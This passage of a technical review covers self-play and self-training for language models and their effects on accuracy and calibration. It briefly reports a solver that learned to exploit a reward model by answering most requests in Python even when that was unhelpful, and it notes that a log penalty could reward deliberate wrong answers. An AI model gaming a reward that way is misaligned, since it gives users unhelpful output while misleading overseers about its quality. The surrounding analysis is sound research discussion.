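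The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program also lost to ring attacks, so the original network type was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely explanation, because an opponent that chooses moves in exactly the same way gives a player little reason to explore. Rated chess players meet many different opponents, whereas KataGo mostly practised against one that shared its blind spots. Tseng and colleagues did not test this explanation by training a comparable program without self-play. KataGo versions released after May 2024 may also be harder to beat.

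### Setting tasks and checking them with code

In the usual form of self-play for language models, one role sets tasks and another solves them. Most language tasks have no winner, so the training program has to determine which solutions are right and which tasks are worth setting.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) answers both questions by running Python code. One language model both sets and solves the tasks. To set a task, it writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain unsafe packages, or give different outputs when run twice. It then hides the program, the input or the output, and the model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

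The solver earns a reward for answers that Python confirms. The task-setter's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if some attempts succeed and some fail, and 0 otherwise

A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, while one it always or never solves earns nothing. The developers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

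The table gives average scores before and after training.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5, 31.6 | 3.4, 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2, 54.9 | 18.8, 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6, 61.6 | 23.9, 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0, 63.6 | 20.2, 43.0 |

The Qwen models gained most in mathematics, although they trained only on code. Some of this gain may come from better use of what they already knew. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored lower in mathematics than the 7-billion one, which suggests that something other than mathematical knowledge, such as the format of its answers, lowered its score. Llama's smaller gain is harder to explain this way, because random rewards did little for Llama models in the experiments described earlier. A copy of Llama trained on human-written mathematics problems gained slightly more on average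 (4.5 points against 3.2).

### Setting tasks and checking them by vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used self-play for mathematics problems written in ordinary language, which Python cannot check directly. They made two copies of a model and trained one to set problems and the other to solve them. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the task-setter receives

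reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for setting many similar problems. The solver then trains only on problems where between three and seven of its ten answers match.

This formula looks similar to the one in Absolute Zero, but it measures agreement instead of success.

| Share of answers | Absolute Zero's reward, if this share is right | R-Zero's reward, if this share matches the label |
|---|---|---|
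| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero justifies its formula with a theoretical result that a learner can learn most from problems it solves half the time. But p measures how often the solver gives its most common answer, not how often it is right. An ambiguous problem can split the solver's answers evenly and earn the maximum reward, even if it has no right answer. A problem that the solver always gets wrong in the same way earns no reward, although the solver would learn a great deal from a correct label.

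Huang and colleagues checked the labels against answers from GPT-4o and, in a separate analysis, Gemini. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Round | Labels right, by GPT-4o | Labels right, by Gemini | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not measured | 42% | 46.5 |

GPT-4o and Gemini can be wrong, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both analyses showed a steep fall. The problems had become harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the first-round solver got 59% of first-round problems right but only 47% of third-round problems. As the task-setter got better at finding problems on which the solver's answers disagreed, the solver's votes became less reliable. *CoVerRL* describes a related "consensus trap", in which training on majority votes makes answers less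 varied and reinforces systematic errors.

Wrong labels may not be the only cause of the later decline. Huang and colleagues point out that a 0.6-billion-parameter model did best after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were right. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the small model's score fell during the second round, when 53% of its labels were right. Still, the larger model improved with labels no better than these. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may also lose diversity or amplify their own biases when they train only on text they generated.

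Using one model for both roles made the problem worse. Label accuracy started at 63% instead of 71%, and the mathematics score peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that this comes from a form of overconfidence, but they did not measure the model's confidence. In Absolute Zero, one model also plays both roles, but Python determines the answers, so the model can't mislabel its own tasks.

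When Huang and colleagues trained four models both ways, R-Zero scored one to four points higher than Absolute Zero in mathematics on all four. This does not mean that votes are better than running code, because R-Zero practised mathematics while Absolute Zero practised programming, and R-Zero's results came from three rounds, before its decline. In general reasoning, Absolute Zero scored higher on one of the four models and almost as high on another.

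The solver's reward is also a poor measure of its progress because it depends on how hard the questions are, just as the score in a game against an earlier copy depends on the opponent. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero, found that the reward dropped sharply whenever the task-setter supplied new, harder questions. The reward can therefore fall while the solver improves, and it could also rise because the questions got easier.

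### Open-ended requests

Neither code nor a vote can easily determine the best answer to requests such as those for writing advice or an explanation of a concept. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model, a separate model trained to score responses. One language model acts as both the task-setter, which writes requests, and the solver, which answers them. The solver gets a higher reward for responses with higher scores, while the task-setter gets a higher reward when the solver's average score is low.

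This form of self-play rewards the task-setter for any request, even an impossible one, that leads to low scores. After 1,000 steps, the task-setter asked for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver also learned to exploit one reward model by answering most requests in Python, even when that was clearly unhelpful.

Kuba and colleagues therefore had a frozen copy of the original model score the quality of each exchange on a seven-point scale, and added this score to both roles' rewards. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But this score is also self-generated, so it could have blind spots too. *J-Zero* (2026) similarly adds a judge to the task-setter and solver.

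GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with those of the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A win rate of about 33% would mean no improvement, because wins, losses and ties would be equally common.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Existing requests, without self-play | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% |

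All three methods produced similar improvements, so the task-setter could replace a collection of human requests in this experiment. The reward model still supplied outside information about which responses people would prefer. The comparison also depends on GPT-4o's preferences, which don't directly measure correctness.

### A small model that writes its own exercises

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) tested whether a model can learn from problems it cannot yet solve if an outside program supplies the answers. Qwen3-4B wrote short Lua programs and predicted each program's output four times. If at least one prediction was wrong, the program went into a training set, with the Lua interpreter's output as the correct answer.

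The training set grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100 over three rounds. In each round, the latest model proposed the new programs, but training restarted from the original model and used the whole set. Schröder ran the procedure four times with different random seeds. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

Afterwards, a separate program generated a fresh exam of 2,340 questions, none of which exactly matched a training program.

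| Model | Programs in training | Correct on the fresh exam |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 8.3% |
| Round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| Round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| Round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| Trained once, on the original model's programs | 900 | 12.4% |
| Trained once, on the original model's programs | 2,100 | 14.6% |

Three rounds of training doubled accuracy. A model trained once, on 2,100 programs that the original model had written and mispredicted, gained about three quarters as much, so most of the improvement did not require a better model to propose the later exercises. The 2.1-point difference could be due to chance (95% interval from −0.2 to 4.6) or to the three-round procedure using 57% more training steps.

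The first round had looked much more effective on an earlier exam, but its gain on the fresh exam was indistinguishable from zero. The earlier exam consisted of 889 questions that the original model had failed, so the model's score could hardly fall, and on another attempt it was likely to correctly answer some questions it had missed by bad luck. This effect, regression to the mean, also complicates the Dunning-Kruger results.

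The exam also shows why the interpreter mattered. The majority answer from four samples of the original model was right on only 8.1% of the questions, no better than a single answer, so over 90% of majority-vote labels would have been wrong. The model already had the underlying ability, since it answered at least 47% of the same questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning. Training taught it to do a little of this work without writing out its reasoning.

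Schröder had tried several other methods before this one.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Learning from rewards for its own predictions | Little change, and no round counted as an improvement |
| Imitating its own verified reasoning | No steady improvement on unfamiliar kinds of task |
| Practising on its own tasks without the manual | Mostly learned the format of the questions |
| Continuing to train the same model on missed programs | Improved in every round in only two of four runs |
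| Training on Python instead of Lua | No reliable improvement by the third round |

Rewards may have failed because the model rarely gave a right answer to reinforce. The interpreter's output supplies the right answer even when all the model's attempts are wrong. Schröder considers these reward experiments too narrow to support a general conclusion. In other tests, a similar loop showed no clear gain on tasks from software repositories or for an agent with 27 billion parameters.

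The model also became less effective at finding its own weaknesses. In the first round, it made at least one wrong prediction on 84% to 93% of the programs it proposed. By the third round, that share had fallen to about half, partly because its predictions had improved. But the procedure did not train the model to propose harder programs, so it had to write more programs to find the same number of useful exercises.

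### When training continues but learning stops

A self-play system can keep changing its parameters after its new tasks have stopped teaching it anything. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, studied this by running R-Zero for 15 rounds. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how hard the next round's text was for it to predict. They call the difference *learnable information gain*:

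gain = average surprise at the new round's text − average surprise at the previous round's text

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the small model assigns to each token. If its average surprise is 2.0 on the previous round's text and 2.3 on the new round's, the gain is 0.3. If the new text follows the same patterns as the old, the gain is about zero.

In one self-play run, the gain reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and a decline began in round 9. Four common warning signs, including the variety of the generated text and the spread of the rewards, fluctuated without indicating the decline.

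R-Zero's design helps explain why the updates continued. It keeps only problems on which the solver's answers disagree, so some answers to each problem usually receive higher rewards than others. The training program rescales these differences to a standard size, and the model keeps learning to prefer one answer to another even when the problems are variations on old ones. Wang and colleagues compare this stage to training a model on its own high-confidence outputs.

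One proposal is to stop when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. However, the gain measures surprise, and surprising text isn't always useful. A batch of random characters would be very surprising, but the model would learn nothing from it. The gain can also be zero even when the text has changed, because the gain equals the difference between the two rounds' distributions plus the change in entropy. If the new text is different but also less varied, the two terms can cancel.

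Yu and colleagues found a similar plateau after three rounds. The average mathematics score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Further rounds brought little improvement or a small loss. These models trained on labels they had generated for existing problems, so badly chosen new tasks can't explain the plateau. Yu and colleagues attribute it to accumulated errors in the labels. It also resembles the earlier finding by Song and colleagues that the generation-verification gap nearly disappeared within two or three rounds.

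Three rounds is not a general limit. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model declined in the fourth round of the original experiments, but not until the ninth round of the longer run. Schröder's model was still improving in its third round, the last one tested.

### Correct answers and useful tasks

In self-play, an external check can label answers correctly and help identify tasks the learner can still learn from. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* that a perfect answer key is not enough to identify those tasks.

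Cowsik and colleagues started with two untrained models. One writes programs in a tiny language where every program runs, and the other learns to predict the bytes that the programs output. The correct answer is always known because it is the next byte. At first, they considered rewarding the program-writer for outputs that were hard to predict. But a program can always make its output harder to predict by adding random bytes, which the learner can never predict or learn anything useful from.

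The reward is instead based on learning progress. It compares the parameter change that a new output would cause with the direction in which the learner's parameters have moved over the most recent half of its training. An output that the learner already predicts well causes almost no change, and random bytes cause changes in unrelated directions, so both should receive little reward. Outputs that build on what the learner has recently learned should receive more. With this reward, the learner became steadily better at predicting text, images and music as computing power increased, although it never trained on any of them. It improved much more slowly when its programs came from a fixed random source.

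The systems combine the two jobs in different ways.

| System | Where correct answers or results come from | How it chooses tasks or opponents |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules of the game | Plays an equally strong copy |
| Absolute Zero | Python | Prefers tasks the solver rarely gets right |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | Prefers tasks that divide the solver's answers |
| Language Self-Play | Scores from a reward model | Prefers requests with low-scoring answers |
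| Schröder's Lua system | Lua interpreter | Keeps programs the model mispredicts |
| Self-play pretraining | Output of the program | Prefers outputs that continue recent learning |

R-Zero uses the same votes to label answers and choose tasks, so it has trouble with both. AlphaZero and KataGo have correct results for every game, but a player facing a copy of itself may never reach the positions that would reveal its weaknesses. Absolute Zero's reward could also favour tasks that the solver gets right only by lucky guessing. Python would label the answers correctly, but the solver would learn little from those tasks.

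R-Zero's experiments also show that the choice of tasks matters. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.0 in mathematics when an untrained task-setter supplied the problems and 49.9 when a trained one did. In a separate comparison, removing the penalty for similar problems lowered the score from 49.1 to 45.8. Removing the filter on agreement had its largest effect on general reasoning, where the score fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

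### Self-play and overconfidence

None of these studies compared stated confidence with accuracy before and after self-play, so its effect on overconfidence is largely unmeasured.

R-Zero's votes provide a little indirect evidence. Its filter kept only problems on which at most seven of the solver's ten answers matched, so if vote share counts as confidence, the solver's confidence on those problems was at most 70%. In the first round, 79% of the labels were correct, judged by GPT-4o's answers, so the solver was underconfident by at least nine points. By the third round, label accuracy had fallen to 63%, while the filter still allowed the same range of vote shares. The underconfidence had probably shrunk and may have turned into overconfidence. But the problems had also become harder, and the filter capped vote shares, so these figures can't show how training changed the solver's confidence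 in general.

The win estimates that AlphaZero-style programs make for each position are another possible measure. The programs learn to make these estimates from games between copies, so the estimates could be well calibrated for such games but badly overconfident against an opponent that knows the ring attack. Researchers could test this by comparing KataGo's estimates with its results against both kinds of opponent. They could run a similar test on language models by training one copy of the solver on votes and another on feedback from code or an answer key, and asking both for their confidence on a fixed set of outside questions after every round.

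## How repeated self-training changes a model's confidence

The simplest way to train a model on its own output uses no reward. The model answers some questions, training makes those answers more likely, and the updated model answers the questions again. Sumit and colleagues ran this loop for five rounds and measured confidence separately from accuracy, which studies of self-training rarely do.

### Five rounds of training on unchecked answers

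The experiment started with Qwen3-1.7B, with long reasoning switched off, and 3,000 trivia questions. In each round, the current model wrote one short answer to every question and was then trained on those answers twice. Nobody checked the answers or selected among them. At each stage, the model took the same test of 600 multiple-choice questions, none of them from the training set. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the letter it chose. The table gives averages over three runs.

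| | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Overconfidence, measured from a calibrated start | about 0 | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth of answers | 86.7% | 80.0% |

The model became more confident in its answers without becoming more accurate, much as people did when they chose between symbols and were not shown the outcomes.

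The most confident fifth contains 120 answers, of which 104 were right at the start of self-training and about 96 at the end. AUROC barely reflected this loss because it gives equal weight to every pair of a right and a wrong answer, wherever they rank. Average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, a larger drop than chance would explain in each of the three runs. The loss matters because people are most likely to accept a model's most confident answers without checking them.

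### Why raw calibration error hid the change

The starting model's confidence averaged 96.3%, so it could rise by less than four points. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was already 0.391, nearly all of it from overconfidence. Over five rounds of self-training, raw ECE increased by only 0.015.

Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the starting model before measuring any drift. They used the correct answers to half of the test questions to find the temperature that best matched the model's confidence to its accuracy. They then applied the same temperature, which averaged about 10.5, to the model from the fifth round and compared that model's confidence with its accuracy on the other half of the questions.

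An example with two options shows why this helps. At a temperature of 10.5, a raw confidence of 99% becomes 61%. If self-training doubles the log-odds of that answer, raw confidence rises only from 99% to 99.99%, while rescaled confidence rises from 61% to 71%. The 4.9 points in the table are on this rescaled scale, so the change would look much smaller in the model's raw probabilities.

Raw ECE can also make a bad change look good, because almost anything that lowers such an overconfident model's confidence reduces the error.

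### Why training on one's own answers need not change anything

If a model trains on exact samples of its own answers, the expected change is zero. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y. Training on y moves the parameters in the direction ∇log p(y), the direction that raises this probability fastest. When the model itself supplies the answers, y comes up with probability p(y), so the average direction is

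Σ p(y)·∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first equality holds because ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y) ÷ p(y). The sum is zero because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 for any parameters, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, and a single adjustable score sets these probabilities. Training on A raises the score in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and training on B lowers it in proportion to 0.7. If the model trains on its own samples, 70% of them are A, so the average change in the score is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. A majority-vote reward reinforces only A, so the score rises and the model becomes more confident in A.

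Individual updates still change the model, because a finite sample never matches the probabilities exactly. But under these conditions the procedure should not steadily raise confidence, so the sharpening must have come from at least one of the two ways the standard loop departed from them.

One cause of the rise in confidence was training on each answer twice. By the second pass, the model has already moved towards the 3,000 answers, so they are no longer a fair sample of what it would write. In the extreme case, the model memorises them. If it gives A a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 questions, it will write A for about 70 and B for about 30. After it memorises these answers, the probability of A is 1 on the first group and 0 on the second. The average is still about 0.7, but the model is now certain of its answer to every question.

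The other was *top-p sampling*, a common setting that cuts off unlikely tokens. With p set to 0.95, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95 and discards the rest. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the program never picks the third and picks the first about 94% of the time. If one token has a probability of at least 0.95, the program always picks it. This happened at 73% of the steps in the model's answers at the start and at 90% after five rounds, so the sampling removed more of the remaining uncertainty as the model's predictions became sharper.

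Sumit and colleagues then changed these settings and measured the entropy of the answers the model wrote, which falls as the model sharpens.

| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Entropy left after four rounds | Change in calibrated confidence, minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.795 | 40% | +4.9 points |
| No top-p cut-off (one run) | 0.856 | 54% | +2.6 points |
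| Half of the answers, fitted twice | 0.881 | 60% | −0.3 points |
| All answers, fitted once | 0.944 | 79% | −1.7 points |
| All answers, fitted once, no cut-off (one run) | 1.003 | 101% | −7.3 points |

With both the repetition and the cut-off removed, entropy stayed flat, as predicted. Repetition caused more of the sharpening than the cut-off did. Part of the benefit of fitting each answer once may come from training less. The run with half of the answers had as many training steps as the run that fitted all of them once, and it achieved more than half of that run's improvement in entropy.

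The last row also shows that the entropy of a model's own answers can stay steady while its confidence on another test changes. Sumit and colleagues suggest two competing effects: fitting tokens the model already expects raises its confidence, while fitting tokens it is unsure of lowers it. This explanation is consistent with all their runs, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

### Remedies during training

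Several remedies for the collapse of self-trained models act directly on confidence. Truncated cross-entropy skips any token the model already gives a probability above 0.9. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. Focal loss multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's probability. If γ is 2, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01 and one with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.25, so training concentrates on tokens to which the model gives low probabilities. Another option is to train on two different sampled answers to each question. The most widely used defence replaces some of the model's answers, here half, with human reference answers.

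| Remedy | Change in calibrated confidence, minus accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy of most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.9 points | 0.704 | 80.0% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −1.9 points | 0.714 | 83.1% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.0 points | 0.715 | 83.1% |
| Focal loss | −13.2 points | 0.742 | 90.8% |
| Two answers per question, no cut-off | −6.9 points | 0.742 | 88.3% |
| Half reference answers | −19.0 points | 0.720 | 88.1% |

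None of these methods measurably changed accuracy. Truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus kept the model calibrated but did not significantly improve its ranking of answers. Focal loss and using two answers per question improved the ranking but made the model underconfident. However, the AUROC with focal loss was not significantly higher than that of the run with half of the answers (0.721), so focal loss may have helped mainly by training the model less.

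A drop in raw ECE can be misleading. With reference answers, raw ECE fell by 0.072, but when the model started out calibrated, it ended up 19 points underconfident.

Overconfidence grew by 4.6 points when the program kept only the half of each round's answers that the model was surest of, but did not measurably grow when the program kept a random half. This result comes from a single run, but it fits the sharpening explanation, since selecting by confidence leaves the model with its least varied answers to learn from. Filtering by confidence can prevent collapse in some theoretical settings, so it may protect accuracy while increasing overconfidence.

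### Recalibrating between rounds

If self-training mostly changes a model's overall level of confidence, adjusting a single temperature each round should be enough to correct it. Sumit and colleagues chose each round's temperature so that the model's average prediction entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. This *entropy matching* doesn't require the answers to the questions.

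For all but one of the training methods tested, entropy matching brought ECE within 0.01 of the value obtained by refitting the temperature with correct answers. It helped most where confidence had drifted furthest. With half reference answers, ECE fell from 0.192 under the old temperature to 0.074. With focal loss, ECE fell from 0.147 to 0.094, about the same as in the standard loop, and the ranking remained better than the standard loop's. In the standard loop, entropy matching left ECE at 0.090 because five rounds had not yet moved confidence far enough for the correction to matter.

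Entropy matching still depends on an answer key at the start, because someone has to calibrate the first model. It also assumes that accuracy stays about the same. If training made the model right more often, holding its entropy at the old level would make it underconfident.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with the method that inspired entropy matching. The method adjusts an instruction-tuned model's temperature to match the probabilities of its base version, which is usually better calibrated. When the two models chose different answers, the base model's confidence concerned its own answer and understated how often the tuned model was right. Suppose the tuned model gives B nearly 100% and the base model gives it only 10% among four options. No temperature can make B less likely than the other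 options, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives each option 25%. The solution was to fit the temperature using only questions on which the models agreed. On MMLU, this reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.24 to 0.09, slightly better than fitting the temperature with correct answers (0.10). *BaseCal* (2026) also uses the base model's confidence and reports results comparable to fitting with correct answers on TriviaQA and MMLU. Both methods correct the effects of instruction tuning, not of repeated self-training, and both would fail if the base model were badly calibrated, as Qwen3-1.7B was in the five-round experiment.

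The timing of recalibration matters when a model repeatedly revises its answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models criticise and rewrite their answers to MMLU questions over several rounds, mostly without changing their parameters. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise over the rounds, and high-confidence answers were less accurate by the fifth round than in the first. Part of this increase may come from worse answers rather than greater confidence, since Llama-2's accuracy fell as it kept revising.

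Huang and colleagues then recalibrated the model before the first revision, after every revision, or once at the end. In their abstract, they report that recalibrating after every revision gives the best expected calibration error (ECE), but in their detailed results, recalibrating once at the end gave a markedly lower ECE than either alternative. For Llama-2, recalibrating at the start or after every revision left ECE higher than not recalibrating at all. They suggest that each revision shifts the model's confidence and undoes earlier corrections. That would explain why recalibrating only at the start failed, but not why recalibrating after every revision did, since that schedule also ends with a recalibration.

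Llama-2 was the one case where recalibrating every round helped accuracy. It answered more questions correctly than with the other schedules, although its accuracy still declined over time. The reasoning model's accuracy rose steadily after a single calibration at the start. Changing the temperature does not alter which answer a model ranks first, so any benefit must have come through the feedback and revisions that followed. Entropy matching never fed the rescaled probabilities back into training, which may be why correcting them every round caused no problems.

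### Teaching stated confidence from the model's own judgment

Temperature changes only how a model's probabilities translate into confidence. Training can also change the confidence the model states in words, and the training target can come from the model itself. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called SECL that uses P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct.

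Models tend to approve any plausible answer they see, so SECL compares a model's approval of its own answer with its approval of alternatives. In simplified form, the target is the answer's share of the total approval. If the model gives 0.9 to its own answer and to each of four alternatives, the share is only 0.2. If it gives each alternative 0.1 instead, the share is 0.69. This comparison should also limit the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, but it can't remove a preference for the model's own answer over the alternatives.

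The program then moves the model's stated confidence towards the target by half the difference between them, counting any difference above 15 points as 15. If the model states 90% and the target is 30%, training aims for 82.5%. A frozen copy of the original model calculates the targets, so they don't drift as the model learns. To save computation, the program trains only for a while after the type of question seems to change. These periods covered 6% to 26% of a stream of 2,000 questions.

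| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the target | ECE after training | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.51, 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.56, 0.55 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.60, 0.52 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 56% to 78%, and accuracy changed by less than a percentage point overall. But three of the four models became worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and Phi's ranking was close to chance after training. The training targets were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.72. The models therefore learned roughly how confident to be on average, but little about which answers to doubt.

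The method also used some knowledge of the right answers. Its target has a temperature setting, and after exploratory runs, Hedna and colleagues chose the value with the lowest ECE for each model. Calculating ECE requires an answer key. For Llama 3.1-8B, the target's ECE ranged from 0.120 to 0.270 depending on the setting, and the higher figure is worse than the ECE of the model's stated confidence before training.

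The improvement was less reliable under other conditions. With the four types of question in reverse order, ECE fell by between 16% and 60%. On a stream of 4,000 questions, the two smaller Llama and Gemma models still improved, but Phi's ECE was higher with training (0.259) than without it (0.192). Phi's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71, although it had fallen on the shorter stream. The method offered no useful training signal to a fifth model, Qwen 2.5-3B, because its true-or-false judgments were slightly worse calibrated than its stated confidence in every setting.

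Hedna and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2-3B to report agreement among ten sampled answers as its confidence. ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.432, and AUROC fell below chance. They explain that a model often repeats the same wrong answer, so training taught it to report high confidence in those answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agreement had an ECE of only 0.093 before training, and a model that copied it accurately would have become better calibrated. Training must have exaggerated the signal, perhaps by teaching the model to state high confidence on questions where its sampled answers would have disagreed. Training on a signal can therefore worsen calibration even when the signal is better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

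### Adding the outcomes

A model can remain overconfident even when its self-training uses an answer key. One established method, STaR, has a model attempt each problem several times and trains it only on the correct attempts. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that this makes models overconfident because they never learn to recognize failed attempts. Their alternative also trains the model to judge all its attempts, including the failures, by answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether each was correct. The table gives ECE on MATH problems, measuring confidence as the probability the model assigns to "yes".

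| Model | Before training | Trained on correct attempts | Trained on "yes" and "no" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Training on correct attempts clearly harmed calibration only in Qwen-3-4B, so the evidence is too weak to support the general claim that it harms calibration. Compared with training on correct attempts alone, adding the verdicts lowered ECE in the four larger models, raised it in the two smallest, and improved AUROC in all six. The AUROC result suggests that training on labelled failures helps a model distinguish its mistakes from its correct answers, even when its overall confidence is too high or too low.

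In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) went further and made the accuracy of stated confidence part of the reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when a forecaster reports the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome, which Hathidara also used to train the household agent.

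Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right but states 90% confidence. Its Brier penalty is 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so the average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. The last column uses the plain difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square.

| Stated confidence | Average squared penalty | Average plain penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
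| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the penalty is the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating how likely it thinks it is to be right. The absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule, and it trains the model to claim certainty whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

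RLCR's reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. For an answer with probability p of being right and a stated confidence of q, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model should state its real chance of success. The first term grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, can instead reward wrong answers. This penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that has a 50% chance of success and says so has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it would get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1, the value of a right answer.

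Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
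| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Rewarding correct answers lowered ECE on HotpotQA, but accuracy had risen by 23 points and AUROC was exactly at chance, so the model answered more questions correctly while its confidence still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar tests, its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse. RLCR improved calibration and discrimination on both HotpotQA and the unfamiliar tests with almost no loss of accuracy, though its ECE of 0.21 on the unfamiliar tests is still high. Prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty, without the calibration reward, did much less, reducing ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

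A proper scoring rule can train a model to be overconfident if it scores the model's confidence against the model's own answers instead of the correct ones. Suppose a model gives its majority answer 90% of the time on a set of questions, and that answer is right on 60% of them. If agreement with the majority counts as success, the model scores best by stating 90% confidence in the majority answer, so the rule trains it to be 30 points overconfident. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models should be trained for consistency between their answers and their descriptions of themselves, often without outside data. But it treats calibration as an exception, since a model can't work out for itself whether its answers are correct.

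### What each signal assumes about the starting model

The methods without outcomes made confidence better or worse depending on what was already true of the model.

| Self-generated signal | Effect on overconfidence | What has to be true of the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answers, each fitted twice | Increased | No starting condition prevents the sharpening |
| Its most confident answers | Increased, in one run | Its confidence picks out right answers |
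| Its own feedback and revisions | Usually increased | It can find its mistakes |
| Agreement as a target for stated confidence | Increased sharply, on one model | It agrees with itself only as often as it is right |
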